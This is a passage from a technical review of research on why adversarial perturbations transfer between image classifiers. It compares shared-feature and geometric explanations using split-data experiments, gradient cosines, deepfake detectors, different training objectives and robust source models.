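Memorised images therefore can't be the only cause of transfer, but the experiment does little to separate the shared-feature and geometric explanations, because both halves of the data come from one distribution and all three networks are of the same general type. Neither explanation easily accounts for the fall in transfer from 98 to 50 per cent. If architecture and training procedure alone fixed the direction of the gradient, swapping the images for others of the same kind should make little difference. A feature that is useful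 across the distribution would also be present in both halves. The lost transfer probably came from chance patterns in the particular 30,000 images. The formula that Kumano and colleagues derived for wide networks predicts such a fall, since networks trained on separate samples share only what their weighted sums of training images have in common.

### Why separate samples can give similar weights

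In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested an explanation for the split-data result: neural networks trained by current methods resemble the linear classifier one would fit to the same data. A linear classifier that generalises learns roughly the same weights from different samples, as in the two-coordinate example, so networks that resemble it will share its adversarial directions even if they have no training images in common. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions, a standard type of linear classifier, that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

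The experiment in the 2014 paper tests whether networks resemble a linear classifier, not whether their weights are stable across training samples. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images using a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to an image according to its distance from learned templates. When the deep network and the linear model both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3 per cent.

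Because the attack was untargeted, digits that look alike could raise agreement between any two models above the 11 per cent or so expected by chance. The 30-point gap between the linear and RBF models is better evidence that the deep network behaves partly like a linear one. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeated the split-data test with five disjoint sets of 10,000 digits, training one model of each of five types on each set. More than 94 per cent of perturbations transferred between every pair of logistic regressions, and at least 49 per cent between every pair of convolutional networks. Support vector machines (SVMs, classifiers that choose the boundary with the widest margin), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were harder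 to fool with perturbations made on another model of the same type.

Stable weights would produce the high transfer rate seen for logistic regression. However, Papernot and colleagues chose perturbations large enough for the source model to misclassify nearly every image. For the networks and logistic regressions, they changed each pixel by up to 0.3, giving a perturbation length of up to 8.4, compared with about 2.8 for the enlarged perturbations in the 2013 experiment. Transfer rates at that size are weak evidence of alignment.

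### Measuring the gradients directly

Demontis and colleagues measured the cosine directly. They trained source and target models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the source and the target, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They trained each kind of model with weak and with strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights.

| Models trained on separate images | Gradient cosine |
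|---|---|
| Two linear SVMs, weak regularisation | 0.14 |
| Two linear SVMs, strong regularisation | 0.88 |
| Two neural networks, no regularisation | 0.65 |
| Two neural networks, regularised | 0.80 |
| Regularised network and strongly regularised linear SVM | 0.79–0.81 |

The first two rows show that good generalisation is not enough for aligned gradients, which puts a condition on the stable-weights argument. The diagram by Charles and colleagues of two very different separating lines also suggests this. The weakly regularised SVMs misclassified 3 per cent of clean test images and the strongly regularised ones 2 per cent, so both generalise well. But only the strongly regularised SVMs learned nearly the same weights from separate samples. Both rows have the same data distribution and architecture, so the difference comes from how strictly the training procedure penalises large weights.

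The last two rows allow a rough estimate of how much architecture matters. Suppose that every model's gradient is a mixture of one direction common to all the models and a remainder that is unrelated from one sample to another. If one model's gradient has a cosine of a with the common direction and another's has a cosine of b, the cosine between the two gradients is ab, or a² for two models of the same kind. The value of 0.88 for the strongly regularised SVMs then gives a = 0.94, and 0.80 for the regularised networks gives b = 0.89. The predicted cosine between an SVM and a network is 0.94 × 0.89 = 0.84.

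The measured value was 0.79 or 0.81, depending on which model was the source. So a linear classifier also shares nearly everything that two of these networks have in common across separate samples, and the networks' architecture can account for little of the directions they share. The same calculation predicts 0.35 for a weakly and a strongly regularised SVM, and the measured values were 0.32 and 0.35.

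This is strong evidence that the data determines the direction, at least on this task. But the task is easy enough that a linear classifier is nearly as accurate as a network, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 50 units. Linear classifiers do badly on colour photographs, so deep networks must use patterns there that a linear classifier can't, and their architecture could have more influence on which patterns they use.

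Fairly small samples were enough to find the common direction. Demontis and colleagues trained a strongly regularised SVM on 1,180 images, and its perturbations of length 2 produced an average error rate of 64 per cent across twelve target models. When they trained it on all 5,900 images, the rate was 69 per cent.

### Perturbations learned from paintings and X-rays

Changing the data distribution is a harder test than drawing a new sample from the same one. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reports success rates of up to about 99 per cent for perturbations learned from paintings, comics or medical images and tested on classifiers of ordinary photographs. This looks like very strong evidence that adversarial directions don't depend on the data.

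The attack by Naseer and colleagues is much weaker evidence of shared adversarial directions across datasets than it appears, because the source and target classifiers in most of the experiments were both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack trains a generator, a network that takes any image and produces a perturbation for it, to fool a fixed source classifier on a collection of images, such as paintings. The paintings replaced only the images used to train the generator. With a ResNet-152 as the source and a VGG-16 as the target, both trained on ImageNet, the generator fooled the target on 87 per cent of images after training on paintings, 89 per cent after comics and 95 per cent after ImageNet photographs.

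One set of experiments changed the source classifier's task by using ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, as the fixed classifier. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs whose predicted class changed when each pixel's brightness could shift by up to 10 out of 255 steps.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
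| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

When X-rays were used throughout, the gain over noise was 17 points for VGG-19 but only about 4 points for the other two networks. The success rate of about 88 per cent in the paper's conclusion is for VGG-19 with changes of up to 32 steps, where random noise alone changed the prediction for 61 per cent of photographs.

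The DenseNet-121 column is weak evidence against the strong form of the geometric explanation. This target had the same architecture as ChexNet, so a direction specific to that architecture should have affected it most, but it showed the smallest gain over noise in all three rows.

The source of the remaining transfer is less clear. Like many medical classifiers, the original ChexNet started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it may have kept sensitivities to patterns in ordinary photographs. Independent noise on each pixel is also a weak control, because a generator produces structured patterns that may disturb any image classifier more than noise does. A fairer control would use similarly structured patterns that were not optimised against a classifier.

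Naseer and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two disjoint sets of 500 ImageNet classes, but used them to compare two ways of training the generator, not to compare shared with disjoint classes. When the classes are disjoint, the two models can't predict the same wrong class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, therefore begin their attack by working out which classes of the source model correspond to which classes of the target. These correspondences could help separate the explanations. If perturbations towards "leopard" in one model reliably led to "spotted fabric" in another, a shared pattern would be a natural explanation, because a direction unrelated to any pattern gives no reason to expect sensible pairs.

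### Separate collections and shared pretraining

A smaller change is to keep the same classes but collect new photographs. Alecci, Conti and colleagues did this in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they downloaded one set of images from Bing and another from Google, and kept 10,000 images in each set. They then varied whether the source and target models matched in image source, architecture and class balance. A mismatch in any of the three made the attacks less successful.

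The drop in transfer success after a change of image source fits the shared-feature explanation, but Alecci and colleagues measured success rates, which depend on margins as well as gradients. For example, if one class is rare in training, the model's boundary tends to move closer to that class, making its images easier to push across, and Alecci and colleagues did find the minority class easier to attack. A change in class balance could therefore alter the transfer rate without changing the direction of the gradients.

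Two details of the design also limit what can be learned from it about independently trained models. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicate photographs within each collection, but the same photograph could still appear in both the Bing and the Google set. Where the image source, architecture and balance all match, they treat the attacker as having full access and attack the target model itself, so the design lacks a baseline of two separately trained models that match in all three. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, adopted the same scheme for detectors of manipulated images, including the full-access baseline.

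Models can also share data through pretraining. Many classifiers first learn from a large general collection of images and then adapt to their own task, so two models with no images in common for the final task may still have learned from the same million photographs. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random weights, using eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Pretraining could increase transfer dramatically. Using different data for the final task reduced transfer considerably, and more so if the architectures also differed.

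Bortsova and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet increased transfer even between networks with different architectures. These networks can't start from the same weights, but they shared the ImageNet data. Shared starting weights, which would support the geometric explanation, could therefore account for the effect only between networks of the same architecture. Transfer also rose most where pretraining improved accuracy most, which suggests that the networks kept patterns useful for the medical task.

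Still, a network might also keep sensitivities that were useful on ImageNet but are useless for X-rays. Two such networks would share a direction that doesn't predict the labels of their current task. Neither explanation describes this case well, because the direction is a useful feature of the earlier data but acts, for the current task, like the leftover weight in the toy version of the strong form.

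### Sixty deepfake detectors

The largest experiment that varies data and architecture together is from September 2026. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated ones. The networks cover every combination of:

- six architectures, three of them convolutional and three transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate;
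- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
- five sets of fakes, namely four types of manipulation separately and all four together.

They perturbed 2,000 fake images to try to fool each of the 60 detectors, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255, and tested the perturbed images on the other 59. One of the two attacks was a version of AutoAttack. The other searched for perturbations that would fool the source detector by a margin and keep working when the image was slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or covered in noise. The average transfer rate was 7.2 per cent for AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent for the second attack.

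The detectors form a complete grid, so Mamede and colleagues could compare pairs that share one property with pairs that don't, while holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the difference in transfer rate, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Attack with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
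| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Type of fakes in training | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Convolutional or transformer family, but not exact architecture | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

All eight differences are statistically significant, so both data and architecture matter. Which matters more depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact architecture mattered about seven times as much as sharing the type of fakes, but it mattered less than sharing the type of fakes under the attack with transformations.

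Two attacks on the same 60 models lead to opposite conclusions about whether data or architecture is more important. This is a problem for any attempt to use transfer rates to divide the causes of alignment into percentages, because the gradient cosine of two models at a clean image is the same whichever attack is run afterwards. Mamede and colleagues suggest that shared architectures produce similar sensitivities close to the image, while shared data lead different architectures to use the same non-robust cues, and that each attack exploits one of these more than the other. A perturbation that has to survive small shifts can't depend on the exact position of each pixel, and architecture may affect how sensitive a model is to those exact positions. This is only a hypothesis, since Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients. They also trained each detector only once, so they could not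 estimate how much the results vary between training runs.

The row for exact architecture probably includes an effect of starting weights. Two detectors with the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining presumably started from the same pretrained network. Based on the grid's design, this applies to 40 of the 90 matched comparisons behind that row. The theoretical work on starting weights suggests that sharing them could produce some alignment on its own.

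In the pretraining row, by contrast, 750 of the 870 matched comparisons had a source and target with different architectures, which could not have had the same starting weights. The gain of 21.3 points must therefore come mostly from something else that different architectures share through pretraining. The obvious candidate is the data, although face recognition and ImageNet classification also have different learning objectives.

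The row for fakes best isolates the effect of the final training data, because the architecture and pretraining are matched. The strong form therefore predicts no difference there, so a difference of 19 points, or even 3, is evidence against it as a full explanation. The result is still consistent with the weak form, since detectors trained on the same fakes may all come to rely on the same brittle cue even when a robust one was available. The comparison may also understate the role of data, because only the fakes differed between detectors, while the real faces came from the same collection.

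Transfer still occurred when both the architecture and the fakes differed. For each target, Mamede and colleagues excluded every source with the same architecture and every source whose training data contained all of the target's fakes. On average, 64.5 per cent of images could be pushed across the target's boundary by a perturbation from at least one remaining source, using either attack. This figure is an upper limit because it counts the best of many attempts, chosen in hindsight. Many of the remaining sources also had the same kind of pretraining as the target.

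### Which combinations have results

The natural way to separate the effects of data and architecture is to test all four combinations of same or different data with same or different architecture. "Different data" can mean new samples from the same distribution or data from a new distribution, and the explanations imply different results only in the second case. The figures below come from studies with different tasks and perturbation sizes, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

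| Training data | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Same images | Nakkiran: 52–83% targeted transfer | Szegedy and colleagues: 96–98% errors |
| Disjoint images, same distribution | Szegedy and colleagues: 27–43% errors; Demontis and colleagues: cosine of 0.80 between regularised networks | Szegedy and colleagues: 22–50% errors; Demontis and colleagues: cosine of about 0.80 between a regularised network and an SVM |
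| Different distribution | Naseer and colleagues, X-rays to photographs: 3 points above noise | Naseer and colleagues, X-rays to photographs: 4–17 points above noise |

Mamede and colleagues trained detectors that provide pairs for every cell of the table except the one for pairs that match in everything, because they trained each configuration only once. But most of these detectors share pretraining with half of the others. The bottom row still lacks gradient cosines for networks that started from independent random weights and learned the same classes from separately collected photographs. Measuring them would require only ordinary classifiers and a third set of images on which to compare their gradients.

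### Random labels as a control

Even a complete version of this design would be ambiguous, because a new distribution changes both the patterns that predict the labels and the general statistics of the images, such as their typical colours, contrast and textures. Networks might become sensitive to the same common textures whether or not these help with classification. Training on random labels separates the two possibilities, because it leaves the images unchanged but removes every pattern that predicts the label.

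Networks trained on random labels are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Multi-attacks* (2023) trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and another with labels that were shuffled and then kept fixed. It then searched for a single perturbation that would change the predictions for many images at once. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack at a given perturbation size, so vulnerability does not require useful features. However, the experiment attacked each network separately, and two networks trained on random labels might be vulnerable in unrelated directions.

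Models trained on disjoint or different data may still have something in common. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) gives an example in which a network trained on random labels then fit another set of random labels faster than a network that started from scratch. The network must have learned something reusable in the first round of training, and it can't have been a rule for predicting labels because the labels were random. If separate networks learn the same thing from images of the same kind, some of their gradients could also align.

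There seem to be no published tests of transfer or gradient alignment between networks trained on random labels. A good test would train each network on separate images with separate random labels and starting weights, then compare the networks' gradients on images none of them had seen. The shared-feature explanation predicts no alignment in this test, because the networks would have no predictive pattern in common.

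Different random labels make the sign of each gradient arbitrary, so the average cosine could be zero even if all the networks were sensitive to the same few directions. The average *squared* cosine avoids this problem because it ignores sign. For gradients spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. If the architecture or the image statistics confined the gradients to the same 100 dimensions, and they were spread evenly over those, it would be 1/100.

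Comparing untrained networks, networks trained on random labels, and networks trained on real labels would then separate the causes. The untrained networks show how much the architecture alone confines gradients. Any increase in confinement from untrained to random-label networks comes from fitting the images without useful labels, and any further increase with real labels is evidence for predictive patterns. One could also compute perturbations on a random-label network and test them on a network trained on real labels. If they caused errors much more often than equally structured noise did, the two networks would share an adversarial direction that the random-label network could not have learned from predictive patterns.

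## Same data, different architectures, objectives and robustness

If models share adversarial directions because they learned the same features of the data, even quite different models should share these directions when trained on the same images. Several studies test this by keeping the images fixed and changing the model's architecture, learning objective or robustness.

Architecture clearly has some effect on how well attacks transfer. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) uses attack transfer to measure how similar 69 architectures are. Changing the architecture altered the similarity score more than retraining the same architecture with new starting weights, a new learning rate or a new weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The comparison doesn't show why architecture matters. It may influence gradients directly, or it may determine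 which useful features a network can learn.

### Learning objectives

A network can learn from images without labels. Li and colleagues compared supervised learning with three objectives of this kind:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal activations to two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and different activations to different images.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
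- Diffusion trains it to remove noise added to an image.

They built a training set in which only non-robust features should predict the label. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image, changed it by a length of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary supervised network responded to it much as to x, and gave it the label of x. They also built a robust set using the method described earlier for the robustified set.

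They trained a network on each set with each objective, fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations using that set's labels, and tested the result on ordinary images. Relative usefulness is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy from training with the same objective on the original images. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training set | Contrastive learning | Reported worst case of the four objectives |
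|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust features | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust features | 0.433 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust features | 0.775 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features | 0.074 | 0.134 |

The last row contains an error. The worst case can't be better than the contrastive result, so it should be 0.074 or lower. Supervised learning scored 0.645 on the same set, so the difference between objectives is very large.

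Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful under one objective and largely useless under others, but "useless" is too strong for CIFAR-10. A relative usefulness of 0.307 would match random guessing (10 per cent) only if a model trained with that objective on the original images reached at most 33 per cent accuracy. The contrastive score of 0.433 corresponds to about 34 per cent accuracy, if training on the original images gave the 78.5 per cent they report elsewhere for a contrastive model.

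They also tested transfer, using the same classification loss for every attack. Perturbations transferred well among a supervised ResNet, DenseNet and Inception network, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Only the comparison of supervised and contrastive learning isolates the effect of the objective, because the masked-image model was a transformer and the diffusion model a U-Net. The main text says the supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNet-50s, but the appendix lists the contrastive one as a ResNet-18. Either way, their architectures differ less than those of a ResNet and an Inception network.

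Changing the objective reduced transfer more than changing the architecture did, which is hard to explain by architecture alone. The result also rules out the claim that the images alone determine which brittle features a network learns, because all the networks learned from the same images.

### Whether unlabelled learning should find the same features

A supporter of the shared-feature explanation can reply that the networks did not really have the same data, because three of the four objectives do not use labels. A useful feature is one that correlates with the label, and training without labels does not reward a network for learning a faint pattern just because it predicts the class.

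The two-coordinate example supports this reply. Suppose a model must compress the two coordinates into one number and then reconstruct them with as little squared error as possible. The second coordinate varies only a tenth as much as the first, so the best linear compression gives it almost no weight, with weights of about (1, 0.05). A classifier built on the compressed number is still right 84 per cent of the time, but its gradient has a cosine of only 0.15 with that of the supervised classifier, whose weights are (1, 10). The two models are therefore vulnerable in very different directions, even though they share the same data and both coordinates predict the label equally well.

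The images in the non-robust set have the same problem. A perturbation of length 0.5 accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the pixel variation in a typical CIFAR-10 image, so learning it would barely reduce the error of a network trained to reconstruct pixels. The network will mostly learn the visible image, which is unrelated to the label the linear classifier later has to predict. The classifier's accuracy should therefore be low, even if the perturbation contains a very good cue for the class.

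The reply is less convincing for a test in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on contrastive, masked-image and diffusion models, then trained supervised networks on the perturbed images. Supervised training favours any pattern that predicts the labels. Yet when the contrastive model's perturbations were added to unrelated photographs, a supervised network trained on them reached only 22.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.8 per cent for a new contrastive network. Perturbations from the other two models gave supervised networks 12 to 14 per cent, barely above chance.

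The contrastive perturbations therefore contain useful patterns that a supervised network largely fails to learn. The network might have found an easier cue in the training set that ordinary photographs lack, but even then the choice of features depends on the objective and not only on whether labels are available. The data seem to contain many predictive patterns, and the training procedure influences which ones a network uses.

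Part of the poor transfer between objectives also comes from the loss used in the attack. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, an attack on the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. Without the random image changes and extra output layers used in contrastive training, the attack lowered accuracy to 59.8 per cent. Pushing the network's activations as far as possible from their original values lowered it to 33.2 per cent, and a direct attack on classification lowered it to 0.8 per cent. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the distinction between objectives is not absolute.

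### Slightly robust source models

Training on adversarial examples is another way to change the model. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations up to a chosen length. For each network, they altered 1,000 photographs to make the network assign each one to a random target class, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table gives the share of these images that other networks also assigned to the target class. ViT and CLIP are both transformers, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

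| Source resists lengths up to | ResNet-50 v2 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 15.3% | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 64.5% | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The first row fits poorly with an explanation based on architecture. ResNet-50 v2 is a slightly rearranged version of the source network, yet it was the hardest to fool of the eight convolutional targets. Its weights came from a different training run and perhaps a different training recipe, and this difference seems to have mattered more than the similar design.

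Making the source network slightly robust made its attacks more effective against every target, including CLIP, which differs from the source in both architecture and objective. Much more robustness made the attacks less effective against ordinary networks. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use.

Springer and colleagues also tested whether the attacks transfer internal features as well as the final class. They changed one image until the source network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to a second image, then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' activations in another network. With an ordinary source network, the average was 0.28 in ResNet-50 v2 and 0.07 in ViT. With a source network trained to resist attacks of length up to 0.1, the averages rose to 0.50 and 0.20. They conclude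 that ordinary networks have few features in common, while slightly robust ones share features with every network tested.

The increases in cosine are more informative than the absolute values. CLIP's cosine was already 0.53 with an ordinary source, although targeted attacks from that source almost never fooled it. The table has no baseline for unrelated images, so a high cosine may only mean that a network gives all images fairly similar activations.

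### Entangled features

To explain why robust training would make features more common across networks, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are parts of robust ones. For example, the shape of a dog is a robust pattern, and the texture of its nose is a small part of that pattern that predicts "dog" but is easy to change. They call such features entangled, to distinguish them from accidents of the dataset that are unconnected to anything a person would recognise.

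A simple example shows how this could affect transfer. Suppose a robust pattern has 100 small parts, all equally predictive, and each ordinary network relies equally on 20 chosen at random. Two such networks share four parts on average, so their gradients have a cosine of about 0.2. A slightly robust network does better to use all 100 parts, because an attacker then has to change more of them. Its gradient has a cosine of about 0.45 with that of any ordinary network, and a cosine of 1 with that of another such robust network. Attacks made on a robust network would therefore transfer to ordinary networks better than attacks made on another ordinary network, even though the target networks had not changed.

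Springer and colleagues tested whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, meaning that they respond to some of the same patterns. They trained networks on adversarially relabelled data, so that the networks would rely on non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images, which should contain only robust features. Accuracy above chance would mean that the features are entangled. ImageNet-9 has nine classes of larger photographs. The robustified rows cover source networks trained to resist perturbations of length 1/16 to 1.

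| Test images | Trained on random-target set | Trained on fixed-target set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, robustified | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet-9, robustified | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The fixed-target results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence because they are only 1 to 4 points above chance. The ImageNet-9 results are much more convincing, at about twice chance. The 21.9 per cent result on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is the lowest for a ResNet-50 in the fixed-target experiment so far, well below the 43.7 per cent that Ilyas and colleagues reported.

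The test assumes that robustified images contain no separate non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues later found that networks trained on such images were still vulnerable mainly through features they shared with other networks. If non-robust features survive robustification, a network could beat chance by relying on them, without entanglement. Crawford and colleagues explain their finding by suggesting that robust features are built from useful non-robust ones. This is close to entanglement, so the two groups agree on the likely relationship even though the test can't isolate it.

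Springer and colleagues give another argument that robust features are more widely shared. An ordinary network correctly classified 79.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust network, but only 58.3 per cent of those rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network. This comparison is biased against ordinary features, because each rebuilt image starts as an unrelated photograph and, as Springer and colleagues note, images rebuilt from less robust networks stay closer to that photograph. The network therefore had to identify the new class even though the image still looked like a different one. That it got 58.3 per cent right suggests that two ordinary ResNet-50s share quite a lot of features.

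### Features or smoother gradients

Adversarial training changes the features a network uses and also makes its loss smoother, so the gradient changes less as an attack moves away from the original image. Perturbations made on a smoother source network could transfer better even if the source shared no more features with the target, because the attack would be less likely to end in a small region of inputs that only the source misclassifies.

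*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* shows where this smoothing comes from. Suppose a training image is at a local minimum of the loss, so that its input gradient is zero. For a perturbation of length up to ε, the worst rise in loss is then about

½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Training on adversarial examples penalises this rise and so pushes σ down. If the gradient is not zero, the training also penalises its length, which discourages the network from relying on non-robust features. The same procedure therefore changes both smoothness and features.

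*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that adversarial training lowers the cosine between a source model's gradients and those of ordinary networks, and that the cosine keeps falling as the training perturbations grow. This doesn't fit the simplest reading of Springer and colleagues' results, in which a slightly robust source has a higher gradient cosine with ordinary networks than they have with each other, as in the example with 100 parts. Most of the gain in smoothness, however, came from the smallest perturbations. An early gain in smoothness combined with a steadily falling cosine would explain why transfer first rises and then declines, without any increase in shared features.

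Other ways of smoothing the source model also work, and some work better. The table shows transfer rates from CIFAR-10 source models, averaged over four convolutional target networks. The Jacobian penalty discourages outputs that change quickly with the input. Sharpness-aware minimisation keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. CutMix replaces part of each training image with part of another and mixes their labels, and label smoothing trains the network to be less than fully confident. For CutMix and label smoothing, the table uses the stronger of two settings.

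| Training of the source model | Untargeted, up to 4/255 | Targeted, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Label smoothing | 33.4% | 15.1% |
| CutMix | 13.1% | 3.0% |

Transfer can improve greatly without training the source model on adversarial examples. This doesn't prove that smoothing alone causes the gain, because a Jacobian penalty also discourages non-robust features. Springer and colleagues' attack already included random image transformations, momentum and blurring of the gradient, which all reduce its dependence on fine local detail. Even with these steps, using a slightly robust source raised the success rate against ResNet-50 v2 from 15.3 to 64.5 per cent. Either the steps smooth the gradient much less than robust training does, or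 robust training also changed the features.

A better test would average each network's gradient over many slightly altered copies of an image, then compare the averages. If slightly robust and ordinary networks share more features, as Springer and colleagues argue, their averaged gradients should align better than those of two ordinary networks. If smoothing is the main cause, averaging an ordinary source network's gradient should recover most of the gain without retraining.

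The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with any simple version of the shared-feature explanation. CutMix uses the same photographs, yet it reduced targeted transfer from 46.1 to 3.0 per cent. The augmentations that made source models generalise best also gave the least transferable perturbations. If more accurate models learned more of the features that other models use, their perturbations should transfer better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes the loss to a shift in the training distribution, since mixed images differ from those the target models saw. If so, "same data" has to mean the images the network sees during training, not the original collection.

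### Robust models with different architectures

The studies so far mostly attack ordinary target models. A July 2026 paper, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, asks whether robust models also share adversarial directions with each other. Its measure starts from the input gradient and replaces the gradient value g for each colour value of each pixel with a single mark:

- +1 if g is above 10⁻⁵
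- −1 if g is below −10⁻⁵
- 0 otherwise

The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps of these marks, averaged over 100 images. If two maps mark the same part of an image with unrelated signs, their cosine is zero on average, so a positive value requires the maps to match in the direction of change, not just in the object's location.

The study compared four ordinary and four adversarially trained (robust) ImageNet classifiers. Each group had a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. Similarity was near zero between ordinary models and between ordinary and robust ones, but consistently positive between robust models, even across architectures.

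Ordinary models may still share something despite the "near zero" result, because the measure ignores the size of each gradient value. Suppose two gradients agree completely on 1 per cent of the pixel values, which contain half of each gradient's squared length, and are unrelated elsewhere. Their ordinary cosine is 0.5, but if every value is above the threshold, the cosine between their maps is only 0.01. The fixed threshold also affects the two groups differently. It removes the many near-zero gradient values in robust models but keeps far more of the small values in ordinary models. Comparing the same share of the largest values in every model would be fairer.

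Transfer rates show the same contrast, although the absolute difference is smaller. With changes of up to 4/255, PGD perturbations made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary models on 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of images. Among robust models, the average transfer rate was 5.8 per cent. But direct attacks on the robust models succeeded only 14 to 42 per cent of the time, so transferred attacks succeeded 10 to 32 per cent as often as direct ones.

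Having the same architecture was not enough for perturbations to transfer. Perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 0.4 per cent of images, and perturbations from the robust model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6 per cent. Perturbations from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the robust ViT-B more often, on 8.4 per cent of images, even though its architecture is very different.

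The same study found similar results for CLIP and three robust image encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. All three start from CLIP's weights and are adversarially fine-tuned, so they are not independently trained. Even so, perturbations from the original CLIP fooled systems using them on at most 0.6 per cent of examples, so robust fine-tuning did not preserve CLIP's adversarial directions. Perturbations transferred between FARE and SimCLIP, which are fine-tuned without labels, almost as well as direct attacks worked (11.6 and 11.8 per cent, compared with 12.8 and 13.8). Transfer to or from TeCoA, whose fine-tuning uses class labels, was only 6 to 7 per cent, so the training objective seems to matter here too.

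### A larger comparison of robust sources

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures to resist changes of up to 2/255. For their main transfer test, they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with an ordinary and a robust version of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 16/255.

Robust models are less accurate on clean images, averaging about 64 per cent compared with 78 per cent for ordinary ones. The last column therefore gives the fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

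| Source and target | Target accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust to ordinary | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary to ordinary | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary to robust | 48.1% | 25% |

The example with 100 parts predicts the order of the first three rows. It gives the same cosine whether an attack goes from a robust model to an ordinary one or the reverse, but the attack's effect also depends on the size of the target's gradient and the input's distance from the target's decision boundary. A robust target has a smaller gradient, which could explain why attacks from ordinary models do so little damage to it.

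The comparison has two weaknesses. The attack allowed changes eight times as large as those the robust models were trained to resist. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also notes that untargeted attacks of this size may succeed partly by damaging the image. In that study, attacks made on a robust Swin-B at 16/255 fooled the ordinary target models on 68 to 96 per cent of images, even though the similarity between robust and ordinary models was near zero.

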